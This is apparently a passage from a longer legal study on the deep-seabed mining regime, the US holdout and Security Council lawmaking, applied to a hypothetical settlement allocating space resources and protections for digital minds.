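By November 1993 sixty states had ratified the Convention, enough to bring it into force a year later. Nearly all of them were developing countries. Without the rich states, the Authority would have had little money and few members with companies able to mine. Governments therefore renegotiated Part XI, and on 28 July 1994 the General Assembly adopted the result by 121 votes to none, with 7 abstentions.

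The 1994 agreement kept the principle of common heritage but removed compulsory technology sharing, the production ceiling and the power of three-quarters of the members to change the system. An amendment to Part XI now needed approval from the Authority's 36-member Council, with no Council member objecting. The agreement also reserved a permanent Council seat for the country with the largest economy when the Convention came into force, which was the United States. If the United States had joined, it could have vetoed any change to the mining rules.

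These concessions changed the terms for states that had already ratified the Convention. Most of them accepted the changes, many through a simplified procedure under which a state that had signed was bound unless it objected. A few have never formally accepted them, though the Authority applies the 1994 rules to all its members.

The other seven countries in the Provisional Understanding eventually joined the Convention. The United States signed the 1994 agreement and was a provisional member of the Authority until 16 November 1998. President Bill Clinton sent the Convention and the agreement to the Senate in October 1994. The Senate's foreign relations committee has considered them several times since, and Clinton's two successors also supported joining, but the full Senate has never given its consent. Opponents thought the 1994 changes didn't go far enough. *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed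 Without Joining the U.N. Convention* (Groves 2012), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, argued that membership would make American companies pay royalties to an unaccountable bureaucracy that would redistribute the money to developing countries. Italy now holds the Council seat that the negotiators designed for the United States.

### An application to two authorities

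The Authority has issued 31 contracts for exploration since 2001 but none for mining, because its members have not agreed on mining rules. They began drafting in 2014 and missed their own 2020 deadline. In 2021 Nauru, a small Pacific country, used a treaty provision that required the members to finish within two years. They missed that deadline too, and another in 2025. Some members don't want mining to start at all. By July 2026, 46 countries supported a ban, moratorium or pause, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

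Nauru was acting on behalf of a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that wants to mine in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a large field of nodules in the Pacific. Another subsidiary has a contract sponsored by Tonga. In March 2025 the company announced that its American subsidiary would seek permission from the United States instead. On 24 April President Donald Trump ordered NOAA to speed up licences and permits for mining beyond national jurisdiction, and the company applied five days later.

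The American applications overlap with areas that the Authority had already contracted to the company's Nauruan and Tongan subsidiaries. These areas lie in zones the Authority had reserved for developing countries. One corporate group has asked two rival licensing bodies for rights to the same seabed. Some observers suspected that the company was using the American applications to hurry the Authority, but the company denies this.

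On 21 January 2026 NOAA changed its rules so that a company could apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together, with a single environmental study covering both. The Metals Company filed a combined application the next day. In August NOAA published the application in the Federal Register, the American government's official journal (The Metals Company, *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License*, 2026).

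Two conservation groups sued NOAA on 30 September for certifying an exploration application from the company. One of them, the Center for Biological Diversity, accuses NOAA in *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) of withholding studies and other material that the 1980 Act required it to show the public. The claim rests on the Act's procedure, not on the Convention, so the court need not decide whether the United States can license mining in the Area. If the groups win, NOAA may have to repeat some steps.

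On 9 November the company said it expected NOAA's decision on both the licence and the permit by mid-December. Its shares rose 13% that morning, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). No decision had been reported as of 5 December 2026.

### Has the ban on mining alone become custom?

Both sides agree that the Convention, as a treaty, does not bind the United States, but they disagree about whether customary international law now contains the same ban. An American delegate addressed this question in the Authority's Assembly in July 2025. The text of the speech, *U.S. Intervention on Agenda Item 8* (2025), describes Part XI as "purely contractual", a phrase American officials had used in 1982. The United States treats the Convention's navigation rules as custom that binds everyone, but it has never said the same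 about the mining rules.

The American delegation also argued that the Authority's members can't create a custom by taking part in its work, because they are only doing what the treaty requires or allows. This is a version of a problem that the American lawyer Richard Baxter identified in 1970. Parties to a treaty follow its rules because they promised to, so their conduct is poor evidence of what they think general law requires. As more states join, fewer are left outside whose conduct could show that the rule exists independently of the treaty. The example settlement would have the same problem, because it would have 150 members and only the 43 outsiders' behaviour would be easy to interpret.

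Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, a researcher in Singapore, relies mainly on governments' claims about states outside the treaty. Governments protested against the 1984 arrangement, and governments from every region condemned The Metals Company's plan in March 2025. A treaty member that tells a non-party it may not mine is doing more than carrying out its own treaty duties. These protests are therefore better evidence than attendance at the Authority's meetings, although some governments may just have been defending a regime they liked.

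The evidence from conduct is weaker. States have refrained from mining the Area for fifty years, but for most of that time mining was too difficult or too expensive. Members that accepted the Authority's contracts and waited for its rules probably thought the law forbade them to go ahead alone, but it is much harder to infer what countries that never had a mining company thought.

The American delegation also argued that if Part XI were custom, non-parties would have a customary right to take part in the Authority as members, and that nobody has ever recognised such a right. But a rule against unilateral mining can become custom without the Authority's membership and voting procedures becoming custom too. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho makes this distinction, and argues that common heritage would be largely useless without the ban. His version has the awkward result that a non-party could gain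 access to the minerals only by joining a treaty it has a right to refuse. Even joining would not yet get it a mining contract, because the Authority has no mining rules.

The American Law Institute's restatement of foreign relations law takes a middle position. As summarised in UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed Without Joining the U.N. Convention*, a copy of Groves's report, it would let Americans mine without joining as long as nobody claims sovereignty over the seabed. On this view nodules are like fish, which a crew can own after catching them without owning the sea. But unlike fish, nodules lie still and take millions of years to form, so a company that plans to work one site for decades needs other companies to keep off it, which in practice is close to claiming the site.

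### Has the United States objected consistently?

Even if the ban is customary international law, the United States might be exempt from it as a persistent objector. The American law professor James Kraska argues that it qualifies. The American delegation didn't use the term in July 2025, but it said that its position had been "clear and consistent" for more than forty years.

Egede replies in *2025 Executive Order on Seabed Mining* that the United States has been an inconsistent objector. He is a law professor at Cardiff and sits on one of the Authority's expert commissions, but he writes in a personal capacity. The table lists the main evidence that he and Cavalcanti de Mello Filho rely on, and how the United States could answer it.

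| American act | Why critics count it as acceptance | Possible American answer |
|---|---|---|
| Voted for the 1970 Declaration | It made the minerals common heritage | It left the meaning to a future treaty, and the United States had opposed a halt to mining in 1969 |
| Passed the 1980 Act | Congress endorsed the Declaration and meant the Act to be temporary | In the same Act, Congress called mining a freedom of the high seas |
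| Signed the 1994 agreement and became a provisional member of the Authority | The agreement reaffirmed common heritage, and a signatory could decline to apply it provisionally, as Morocco did | A state can't become a party to the agreement without joining the Convention |
| Supported common heritage for the Area's minerals in UN talks in 2016 | It endorsed the principle as the Convention sets it out | It was trying to stop states from extending the principle to marine genetic resources |
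| Signed the 2023 agreement on marine life beyond national jurisdiction | It names common heritage as a guiding principle | The United States has not ratified it |

Whether the United States has objected consistently enough depends on which rule is at issue. It has repeatedly accepted that the minerals are in some sense common heritage, so it can hardly claim to have always rejected that principle. It has been far more consistent in opposing a ban on mining outside the Authority. American officials stated this opposition in 1982 and 1983 and repeated its substance in 2007 and 2010. Presidents who asked the Senate to approve the Convention were not conceding that it already bound the country, and their requests make more sense if they thought it did not.

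The 2016 statement is the most damaging item. Article 137 is part of how the Convention sets out common heritage, so a foreign lawyer could read the statement as accepting the ban as well. If one contradiction is enough to end an objection, the United States may have lost its exemption. It would have a respectable but uncertain case if a court looked at the whole record.

Cavalcanti de Mello Filho also relies on the American signatures. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that signs a treaty subject to ratification must not defeat the treaty's purpose until it has made clear that it does not intend to join. The United States has never withdrawn its signature from the 1994 agreement, and licensing a rival mining system appears to defeat that agreement's purpose. But a signature probably cannot restrain a state for over thirty years while its legislature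 declines to act. A president could also end any obligation by sending a letter stating that the United States does not intend to join, as George W. Bush's administration did in 2002 for the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

He also argues that common heritage is a peremptory norm, which would make any objection irrelevant. This is much harder to prove. The International Law Commission did not include it on its list of peremptory norms, and in the 1980s eight industrial countries were arranging to mine outside the Convention. Article 311 does forbid the parties to make agreements that depart from common heritage, but this shows only what they promised one another.

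The United States has to win only one of the two main arguments, over custom or over its exemption. Its critics also have no court in which to sue it, because the United States has not accepted the Convention's tribunals and in 1986 ended its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction.

The Authority can ask the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, for an advisory opinion. In July 2026 the Authority's members discussed asking about the legal implications of activities outside the Convention. An opinion would not bind the United States, but it would clarify what the Convention requires of members and their companies, and it might make projects under American licences harder to finance.

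### What members can do without binding the holdout

Members can refuse to treat an American miner as the owner of what it brings up. The Authority says that Article 137 obliges them to do so. If nodules mined under an American permit were shipped to a smelter in a member country, and another company with an Authority contract for the same site sued there for the cargo, the court could disregard the permit. In the Namibia case of 1971, Judge Fouad Ammoun of the International Court of Justice wrote that people who knowingly bought goods that did not belong to the seller could be liable for damages. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho applies this to nodules, which he says belong to humankind. Ammoun spoke only for himself, but a smelter's lawyers would have to mention the risk, and an insurer or a bank would have to price it.

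Lack of recognition has already deterred one large company. NOAA issued four exploration licences in 1984, and Lockheed Martin holds the two that remain. The company put off exploration at sea because it wanted secure rights that the Authority would recognise, and the United States would have to join the Convention for it to get them. NOAA warned in 2017 that any rights under its licences "are not secured internationally". Since the 2025 order, however, Lockheed Martin has reportedly considered letting other companies mine its sites, so it may now think American support is worth more than recognition.

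Article 139 also requires each member to ensure that its nationals, and companies that it or its nationals control, follow Part XI. A member that fails to take the necessary measures is liable for the resulting damage. This matters to The Metals Company, which is Canadian and depends on firms from other member countries. Its engineering partner, Allseas, is Dutch-Swiss, and the South Korean firm Korea Zinc has invested in it. According to experts cited by the Congressional Research Service, a member that let its citizens take part in American-licensed mining would break the Convention, and any other member could take it to the tribunal in Hamburg.

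The Authority can use its existing contracts to put pressure on the company. In July 2025 its Council told the secretary-general to seek information from contractors at risk of breaking the rules (Bloomberg Law, *Seabed Regulators to Question Mining Firms Seeking US Licenses*, 2025). At the Assembly that followed, Brazil stressed the need to protect the integrity of the contracts (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). The Authority says it could suspend or end a contract or impose a fine, but it has no precedent for doing so in a case like this. It also regards only the Nauruan and Tongan subsidiaries as its contractors, which makes it harder to punish them for what the parent company or its American subsidiary does. Both have brought cases against the Authority over its procedure for investigating them, and the Chamber has issued provisional orders.

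Nauru shows how a member can weaken the regime from inside. In 2025 it updated its agreement with the company's subsidiary and promised not to oppose, obstruct or criticise the American application or any mining under it, except to defend its own rights or reputation. When one of the Authority's commissions questioned agreements of this kind, Nauru answered that it supported common heritage but was not responsible for the independent acts of a non-party. That is true of the American decision to issue a permit, but it is a poor defence of Nauru's own promise, especially as Article 139 requires members to control companies, not just refrain from mining themselves.

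Other states could also retaliate over navigation, short of a trade ban. Coalter Lathrop, an ocean law expert at Duke University, warned in a Duke Law article (2026) that licensing the mining could endanger other American interests. The United States says the Convention's rules on passage through straits and coastal waters bind every state as customary law, and its navy relies on other countries to respect them. A coastal state that disliked those rules could ask why the United States gets to choose which parts of the Convention apply to everyone.

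None of these measures would do much if the miner could sell everything at home. The American government wants the minerals partly to reduce its dependence on China, so it could buy them itself or protect buyers from losses. A foreign court would also struggle to trace the metal after a smelter has mixed it with metal from other mines. Refusing to recognise the miner's title makes the business more expensive and may drive away cautious partners, but it can't stop a wealthy country that is willing to pay.

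### What this means for clause 2

If the permanent member wanted better terms under clause 2, it could wait for the 150 members to offer them. It might say it could join if the human share of space resources rose from 10% to 20%, and the members might agree because a division without it would be hard to defend. The increase would come out of the digital minds' share, though they might have no vote on the change. The permanent member's legislature could then refuse to ratify anyway, as the Senate has. The members could protect themselves by making each concession take effect only when the permanent member joined and letting the offer expire after a few years.

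The 1994 concessions were still worthwhile for the seabed regime. They helped bring in Britain, Germany, Japan and most other industrial countries, which left the United States without the allies whose licences had once supported its own. A better offer on clause 2 might likewise bring in the other 42 holdouts, even if the permanent member never accepted it.

A state that has objected to the settlement since the first draft should be careful about which early resolutions it supports. Governments might begin with a resolution that digital minds deserve a fair share of the universe, and leave the size of that share for later. The objecting state could vote for it out of decency or because it seemed to commit it to nothing. Fifty years later, other states might cite the vote as acceptance of the 90/10 division. If the objecting state wants to support the general idea, it should say when it votes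 that it accepts no limit on what it may take until it ratifies a treaty that sets one.

Refusing to recognise a holdout's title to what it mines would work less well in space than at sea. Nodules are worth little until a ship brings them to a smelter, which may be in a member country. A state that mined an asteroid could use the metal to build solar panels and computers nearby, without bringing any to Earth. The 150 could declare the state's title void, but the state would not need a buyer, an insurer or a port in any of them. They could also refuse to buy computing services from the holdout, but this would matter only if it wanted foreign customers.

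The United States has a space law that resembles its seabed Act. Since 2015, it has allowed its citizens to own resources they extract from asteroids, while disclaiming sovereignty over the asteroids themselves. A holdout from clause 2 could similarly argue that it was taking material without claiming territory.

The permanent member could also offer to share on its own terms. In April 2025, Trump ordered officials to report on whether an international system for sharing the benefits of seabed minerals was feasible, although his order did not mention common heritage. The permanent member could likewise set up a fund that gave digital minds 20% of whatever it mined, and invite other countries to join. The minds would get far less than under clause 2, but the permanent member could deny that it was taking everything for itself, and some of the 150 might prefer its version.

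The members would be in a much stronger position if their licensing system worked before anyone could reach the asteroids. The seabed regime had a long head start, but it still has no mining rules more than thirty years after the Convention came into force, while NOAA can now handle a company's two applications together. An applicant can reasonably complain that the Authority forbids mining without permission but has no way to give it. If clause 2 left the 150 arguing for decades over how to hold the digital minds' share, the permanent member could make the same complaint while its machines were already at work. A later court ruling could at most award compensation, which the permanent member would still have to agree to pay.

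## Security Council resolutions that bind every state

Every member of the United Nations must carry out the Security Council's binding decisions, because it agreed to do so when it joined. It cannot opt out of them as it can opt out of a treaty by refusing to sign, or out of most customs by objecting in time. In 2001 and 2004 the Council used this power to impose general rules on all states. Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, observed that rules made this way override both a state's freedom to stay out of a treaty and its freedom to object persistently to a custom. If the Council adopted part of the example settlement, the objector would have to comply at once, but the permanent member could veto the resolution.

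### From a vote to a duty

The Council has fifteen members. Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States sit permanently, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two years each. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, any decision that isn't procedural needs nine votes, and a permanent member can veto it by voting against it. Abstaining doesn't count as a veto. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when the Council acts under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter on threats to the peace, so a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself.

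To use Chapter VII, the Council must first determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures under Article 41, such as trade bans, or turn to armed force under Article 42 if it considers those measures inadequate. Under Article 25, UN members must "accept and carry out" its decisions. This duty falls on the whole state, including its parliament and courts, according to *Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (2008), a study by the independent organisation Security Council Report.

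Article 103 gives a member's duties under the Charter priority over its other treaties. In 1992, Britain and the United States demanded that Libya hand over two men accused of blowing up an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. Libya answered that a 1971 treaty on aviation security allowed it to try them at home, and it asked the International Court of Justice to protect that right. While the judges were deliberating, the Council ordered Libya to comply. The Court then refused Libya's request because the Council's order appeared to prevail over the treaty. A Council order could also override any trade agreements that guaranteed the objector a market for computing services.

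A single resolution can mix orders with advice. "Decides" normally introduces an order and "urges" does not, but the meaning of phrases such as "calls upon" is disputed. Governments also disagree about whether the Council can issue binding orders without acting under Chapter VII. The International Court of Justice held in its Namibia opinion that it can, but Britain and France rejected that view. Governments disagreed again in March 2024, when the Council demanded a ceasefire in Gaza without mentioning Chapter VII. The United States called the resolution non-binding. *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council* (Wang, 2025) notes that China, Slovenia and Sierra Leone were among the members that insisted it was binding.

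It is less certain that Council resolutions bind states outside the UN. Article 2(6) of the Charter requires the UN to ensure that non-members follow the Charter's principles as far as peace makes necessary, but non-members never agreed to that article. In the 1960s the Council only urged them to follow its sanctions, but in 1977 it began addressing orders to "all States". Switzerland and West Germany, while still outside the UN, cooperated with some sanctions but stressed that they did so voluntarily. Hardly any state is outside the UN today, but an independent colony on Mars might be, and it could also insist that any cooperation was voluntary.

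### How injustice inside a state became a threat to the peace

The Charter's drafters were thinking mainly of armies crossing borders. In November 1965, however, the white minority government of Southern Rhodesia, a British colony, declared independence to avoid majority rule. In April 1966 the Council authorised Britain to use force to stop oil reaching the colony through Portuguese Mozambique. That December it declared the situation in Rhodesia a threat to international peace and imposed its first mandatory economic sanctions, ordering members to stop buying the colony's main exports and to stop selling it oil and arms.

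Some members had resisted calling Rhodesia a threat to the peace because of the measures that might follow. In 1968 five African and Asian members proposed a resolution "acting under Chapter VII" as a whole, which would have left open the use of force. Britain wanted to cite only Articles 39 and 41. Security Council Report describes the result as a compromise that combined mostly British measures with the African and Asian members' wording. That wording then became the Council's usual formula.

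The United States had voted for the sanctions against Rhodesia, but in 1971 Congress passed a law that let American companies import its chrome, and the imports continued until 1977. The Council could not punish this breach because the United States could have vetoed any attempt. The permanent member in the settlement might therefore support a binding resolution and later ignore it.

In November 1977 the Council imposed an arms embargo on South Africa, its first mandatory sanctions against a UN member. It condemned apartheid in the same resolution, but it identified South Africa's acquisition of arms as the threat to the peace. South African forces had attacked neighbouring countries, so the Council didn't have to decide whether racial oppression alone would have been such a threat.

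Both cases support asking the Council to enforce clause 1, the ban on cruelty to digital minds and on forced labour by them, because they show that a government can't keep the Council out just by calling its conduct an internal matter. But both also involved a real danger of war between states. The argument for enforcing clause 1 would be stronger if a country's treatment of digital minds was provoking its neighbours, or if mistreated minds were escaping across networks and attacking systems abroad. A company that quietly tormented conscious software on a private server would be doing something terrible, but it wouldn't obviously be threatening the peace.

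The Council has since interpreted the phrase even more broadly. At a summit in January 1992, its members declared that economic, social, humanitarian and ecological instability could also threaten peace (Ahrnens, 2007, *A Quest for Legitimacy*). In 2014 it treated the Ebola epidemic in West Africa as a threat. These cases still concerned a particular place or outbreak, whereas the resolutions of 2001 and 2004 covered a whole category of danger and required every government to pass specific laws.

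### Counter-terrorism rules for all states

On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373. It ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets without delay and deny support to terrorist groups. It set no end date and created a committee to review each state's reports on the steps taken to comply.

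Many of these rules came from a 1999 treaty on the financing of terrorism. Musmeci (2023), in *Taking Stock*, notes that only four states were parties to the treaty when the Council acted. The Council made selected parts of it binding on every state. The treaty now has 188 parties, and Musmeci credits the resolution with much of that growth. A government that already had to follow many of the treaty's rules had little reason not to join.

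The Council held no open debate, so states had little chance to object beforehand. Most welcomed the resolution afterwards, but in the following years poorer countries complained about the burden of reporting, and Ahrnens found that they were overrepresented among governments that reported late. Some African governments told the committee that they had more urgent problems than terrorism.

### What states objected to in 2004

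Existing treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons dealt mainly with governments, so they did little to stop terrorists or smugglers from acquiring such weapons. The United States and Britain wanted the Security Council to fill this gap. *Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan, 2005) traces the resolution's drafting from October 2003. Until March 2004, the formal negotiations involved only the Council's five permanent members. Early drafts called on states to "interdict" suspicious shipments if necessary, and China agreed to the text only after that word was removed.

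Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland then asked for a public debate. More than a quarter of the UN's members signed up to speak on 22 April. The Philippines, which had no such weapons, told the Security Council, "Those who are bound should be heard." Spain, a sponsor of the draft, said that the Council was "legislating for the entire international community". Algeria said that the Charter gave the Council no mandate to legislate, but accepted the resolution as an exceptional response to an urgent danger. Indonesia and Iran also denied that the Council could act as a global legislature.

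Pakistan was the most persistent critic on the Council. It had nuclear weapons but had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it suspected that the Council might use the new committee to question it about this. It also thought that five states with both nuclear weapons and vetoes were poorly suited to supervise everyone else. The sponsors revised the draft three times.

| Concern | States that raised it | What the sponsors did |
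|---|---|---|
| The Council was telling parliaments what laws to pass | Brazil | Added that states would act "in accordance with their national procedures" |
| The text might impose treaties that a state had refused to join | India, Pakistan | Limited references to treaties to the states that were parties to them |
| The new committee had no clear lifespan | Algeria, Pakistan | Gave it no more than two years |
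| The text was one-sided without a commitment to disarmament | Algeria and others | Added a paragraph encouraging states to carry out disarmament treaties they had joined |
| Chapter VII might become an excuse for force | Pakistan, Nepal, Cuba | Kept Chapter VII, but Britain said that enforcement would need a new decision |
| The Council's rules should last only until states agreed a treaty | Egypt | Set no such limit |

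All fifteen Council members voted for Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004. It requires every state to refuse support to non-state actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to ban them from acquiring such weapons, and to control related materials. Pakistan voted in favour but repeated that the Council "cannot legislate for the world", according to the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004). It also said it would not allow inspections of its nuclear sites.

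The debate improved the resolution, but not all of the concessions lasted. The Council set up the committee for two years at most, and the committee's mandate now runs until November 2032. A holdout that is offered a short trial period should therefore ask who can extend it. The rules themselves have no end date and are hard to repeal. Repeal needs nine votes and any permanent member can veto it, so one permanent member could keep a rule in force after the other 192 states had changed their minds.

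### Thirty years of payments from Iraq

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a coalition led by the United States drove it out the next February. In April 1991 the Council adopted Resolution 687, which held Iraq liable for the losses its invasion had caused and provided for a compensation fund. Iraq accepted the terms under protest, saying it had no choice. In August *Resolution 705 (1991)*, which the Council adopted under Chapter VII, capped the payments at 30% of Iraq's annual oil exports.

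The share fell over time, as UN Compensation Commission's *The Compensation Fund* and a United Nations (2017) document on the last stage record.

| Period | Share of Iraq's oil export revenue |
|---|---|
| From 1991 | 30% |
| From December 2000 | 25% |
| From May 2003 | 5% |
| 2018, when payments resumed after a break | 0.5% |
| 2019 | 1.5% |
| From 2020 | 3% |

People, companies and governments submitted about 2.7 million claims for $352 billion, according to TRT World's *UN ends Iraq's requirement to pay victims of Kuwait invasion*. The commission that examined the claims awarded $52.4 billion, about 15% of the amount claimed, to about 1.5 million claimants. It made its last payment, $629 million to Kuwait, on 13 January 2022 (date from Global Issues' *Iraq makes final reparation payment to Kuwait for 1990 invasion*, 2022). In February 2022 the Council voted unanimously to close the scheme.

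Most Iraqis had no say in the invasion of Kuwait, but they kept paying compensation for almost nineteen years after the dictator who ordered the invasion fell. Some of the taxpayers of 2022 had not been born when Iraq invaded in 1990. The payments were still easier to justify than a general tax, because they compensated identifiable victims for losses that Iraq had caused. The Council also required the scheme to take account of the needs of Iraq's people and what its economy could afford.

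### May the Council make general laws?

Musmeci sets out the main positions in the dispute that followed the resolutions of 2001 and 2004. The German lawyer Stefan Talmon argued that a threat to the peace can be general as well as specific, since Article 39 covers "any" threat. In his view, the Council may make general rules, but only where the rule has a genuine link to maintaining peace. The American lawyer Eric Rosand reached a similar conclusion on more practical grounds. Terrorist networks have no fixed location and treaties can take years to negotiate, so a Council that could respond only to particular crises would often act too late.

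Matthew Happold disagreed. He read the Charter as a constitution that gives each UN body its own job, and he thought the Council's job was essentially to react to crises, not to make general rules for an unlimited future. Before 2001, the Italian lawyer Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz had similarly argued that the Council could interfere with states' rights only as far as needed to enforce the peace.

Some critics' further objection, that the Council has taken over the General Assembly's work, is less persuasive, because the Assembly can discuss and recommend new laws but can't impose them on states either. If the Council has taken anything, it is each state's right to refuse a treaty. The better argument against Talmon is that a measure to restore peace can end once there is peace, but no one can say when terrorism in general will be over, so the Council's emergency power becomes permanent.

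Musmeci agrees that the Charter did not originally give the Council power to legislate, but thinks governments have since accepted that it can legislate on terrorism. Lawyers can use how parties apply a treaty as evidence of what it means. More than a hundred states backed a 2014 resolution requiring governments to prosecute people who travel abroad to join terrorist groups. Sixty-six sponsored rules on passenger data in 2017, and 69 sponsored rules on terrorist financing in 2019. He found almost no complaints about the Council's authority, though Egypt objected in 2017 to "new and costly obligations".

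He also suggests that they were enthusiastic because the Council never defined terrorism, so a government could use its resolutions against peaceful opponents. Their support is therefore weaker evidence that the resolutions were legitimate, because the people harmed by such a rule may have no say in whether their government accepts it. A resolution against "dangerous digital minds" could become popular for the same reason, since governments might use it to delete any mind that criticised them.

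Wang argues that the Council learned from the reaction to Resolution 1540 and has largely refrained from legislating over the past decade. The resolutions of 2017 and 2019 seem to weaken that claim, but they concerned terrorism, on which the permanent members could agree. These members seem unlikely to agree on who owns the asteroids, since they could not agree even about weapons in space. In April 2024 Russia vetoed an American and Japanese draft on keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit, and a broader Russian draft failed to win the nine votes it needed the next month.

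### Limits on the Council, and who enforces them

Article 24 requires the Council to act in accordance with the UN's purposes and principles, which include human rights and self-determination. Peremptory norms, such as the ban on slavery, also limit the Council. These limits matter little unless somebody can rule that the Council has exceeded them, and the Charter gives no court a general power to do so.

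The war in Bosnia raised the question of whether a Security Council resolution can be invalid. In 1991 the Council banned arms sales to all of Yugoslavia. Bosnia later argued that the ban left it unable to defend its people against genocide. Elihu Lauterpacht, whom Bosnia had appointed to sit on its case at the International Court of Justice, wrote in 1993 that the embargo might be invalid if it made UN members unwilling accomplices to genocide. The rest of the Court did not rule on this, and the embargo stayed in force. By the same reasoning, a resolution ordering states to return escaped digital minds to their owners might be void if the ban on slavery had come to cover digital minds.

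Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of crimes against prisoners and civilians, challenged the Council's power more directly. The Council had created the tribunal that was trying him, and his lawyers argued that nothing in the Charter allowed it to set up a court. In 1995 the tribunal's appeals judges considered the question over the prosecution's objection that they had no power to do so. They held that the Council's powers were broad but limited, then ruled against Tadić because Article 41 only gives examples of the measures the Council may take. Since a ruling for Tadić would have abolished the judges' own court, their holding that the Council's powers are limited is more persuasive than their decision that it could create the tribunal.

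Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, had more success. In October 2001 a Council committee put him on a list of people suspected of supporting al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets as the Council required. Nobody showed him the evidence. A lower European court held in 2005 that it could check the Council's decision only against peremptory norms, and it found no violation. In 2008 the European Court of Justice left the Council's resolution alone but annulled the European regulation that carried it out, as it applied to Kadi, because he had no fair chance to defend himself and the freeze unjustifiably restricted his property rights.

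The freeze continued because the EU listed him again, and he had to go back to court. The UN took him off its list in 2012, and he won his final European appeal in 2013. Meanwhile, the Council had created an independent ombudsperson to review requests from people on the al-Qaeda list. The case shows that a court can make a Council decision hard to apply without claiming power over the Council.

Suppose a Council committee listed certain digital minds as illegal copies and ordered every state to shut them down. The company that owned them could use Kadi's argument and demand to see the evidence. The minds would have a stronger complaint, since they could lose more than money, but they couldn't bring a case in a country that denied them legal personhood. A fair system would need an advocate who could appeal on a mind's behalf before anyone shut it down.

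### Gaza and Iran in 2025

On 17 November 2025 the Council adopted Resolution 2803 by thirteen votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. The resolution endorsed President Donald Trump's plan for ending the war in Gaza. It welcomed a new body, the Board of Peace, as a transitional administration for the territory and authorised an international force that could use "all necessary measures" to carry out its mandate. The Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank, welcomed the resolution. Hamas rejected it, and the people of Gaza did not get a vote on it.

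The Council has put territories under outside administration before. In 1999 it placed Kosovo and East Timor under UN control, though the East Timorese had first voted for independence. The plan for Gaza gives Palestinian technocrats a part in daily administration but puts the Board above them. It refers to Palestinian statehood only as something for which conditions may eventually exist. The authorisation for the Board and the force runs until 31 December 2027 unless the Council changes it.

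Resolution 2803 doesn't mention Chapter VII by name, and it is weak evidence that the Council could impose a settlement on all states, since it concerns one territory after a war. It more closely resembles what might happen to the digital minds. The 150 members could create a board to manage the minds' 90% of space, with a few approved minds handling routine business, and promise self-government once the board decided the minds were ready. An expiry date would at least force the Council to reconsider, unless it renewed the mandate by habit.

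The return of UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025 suggests a way around the veto, but a permanent member would have to agree to it in advance. When the Council lifted those sanctions under the 2015 nuclear agreement, it arranged for them to return thirty days after a party to the agreement complained of a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed. China and Russia disputed the sanctions' return but couldn't veto it, because it required no new resolution. The 150 could ask for a similar arrangement if the permanent member ever agreed to the settlement's terms in return for something it wanted, but that member has no reason to give up its veto while it rejects the settlement.

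### Which clauses the Council could impose

Clause 3, the limit on copying minds, is the clause best suited to the Council's security powers. Rapid copying could let one state or company raise an enormous workforce or army before its rivals could respond, and a ban that missed one country would protect nobody. Following the model of Resolution 1540 (2004), the Council could order every state to license large computing facilities, stop private groups from making unlicensed copies, and report on its laws, while letting each parliament choose the penalties.

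That model has a large gap, because Resolution 1540 targets non-state actors and does not require governments to give up their own weapons. A resolution that stopped companies from copying minds but left national laboratories free to do so would suit the permanent member, which might even sponsor it. The objector could then reply, as Pakistan did, that the states with the most dangerous programmes were making rules for everyone but themselves.

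If the Council did adopt clause 3 for governments too, the state that had objected would be bound despite its protests. The state that withdrew from the settlement would also remain bound, because its duty would come from the UN Charter. The community inside a member state would have no direct say, since the Council would address its government.

Clause 4 requires states to pay into a common fund. The only precedent for compelling a state to transfer national income under Chapter VII is Iraq, which had to pay because it had invaded Kuwait and stopped once it had paid the compensation awards. A state that rejects the settlement would owe money without having harmed anybody, and its payments would have no fixed total. The precedent would fit better if a state had forced digital minds to work for years, because the Council might then order it to compensate them from the profits. All UN members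 also pay dues, but the General Assembly sets these under a different part of the Charter, and they fund the organisation itself.

Clause 2, the division of space, fits the Council's powers worst. A state doesn't threaten the peace merely by hoping to own more than its part of the human tenth, and permanently allocating property goes well beyond stopping a conflict. Resolution 687 dealt with the border between Iraq and Kuwait, but when the Council confirmed the result in 1993, it insisted that the surveyors had not reallocated territory. They had marked a line that the two countries agreed on in 1963. Under clause 2, there would be no previously agreed line to mark. If rival fleets were about to fight over an asteroid, the Council could prevent the fighting by ordering both to stay away, without giving 90% of the asteroid to digital minds.

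### Could such a Council legitimately bind the rest?

The permanent member can veto each of these measures, including measures against a friendly state. After a veto, the General Assembly can debate the matter and recommend action, but its recommendation would not bind any state. In practice the Council could bind the objector and the other weaker holdouts, but not the state whose refusal would do the most damage.

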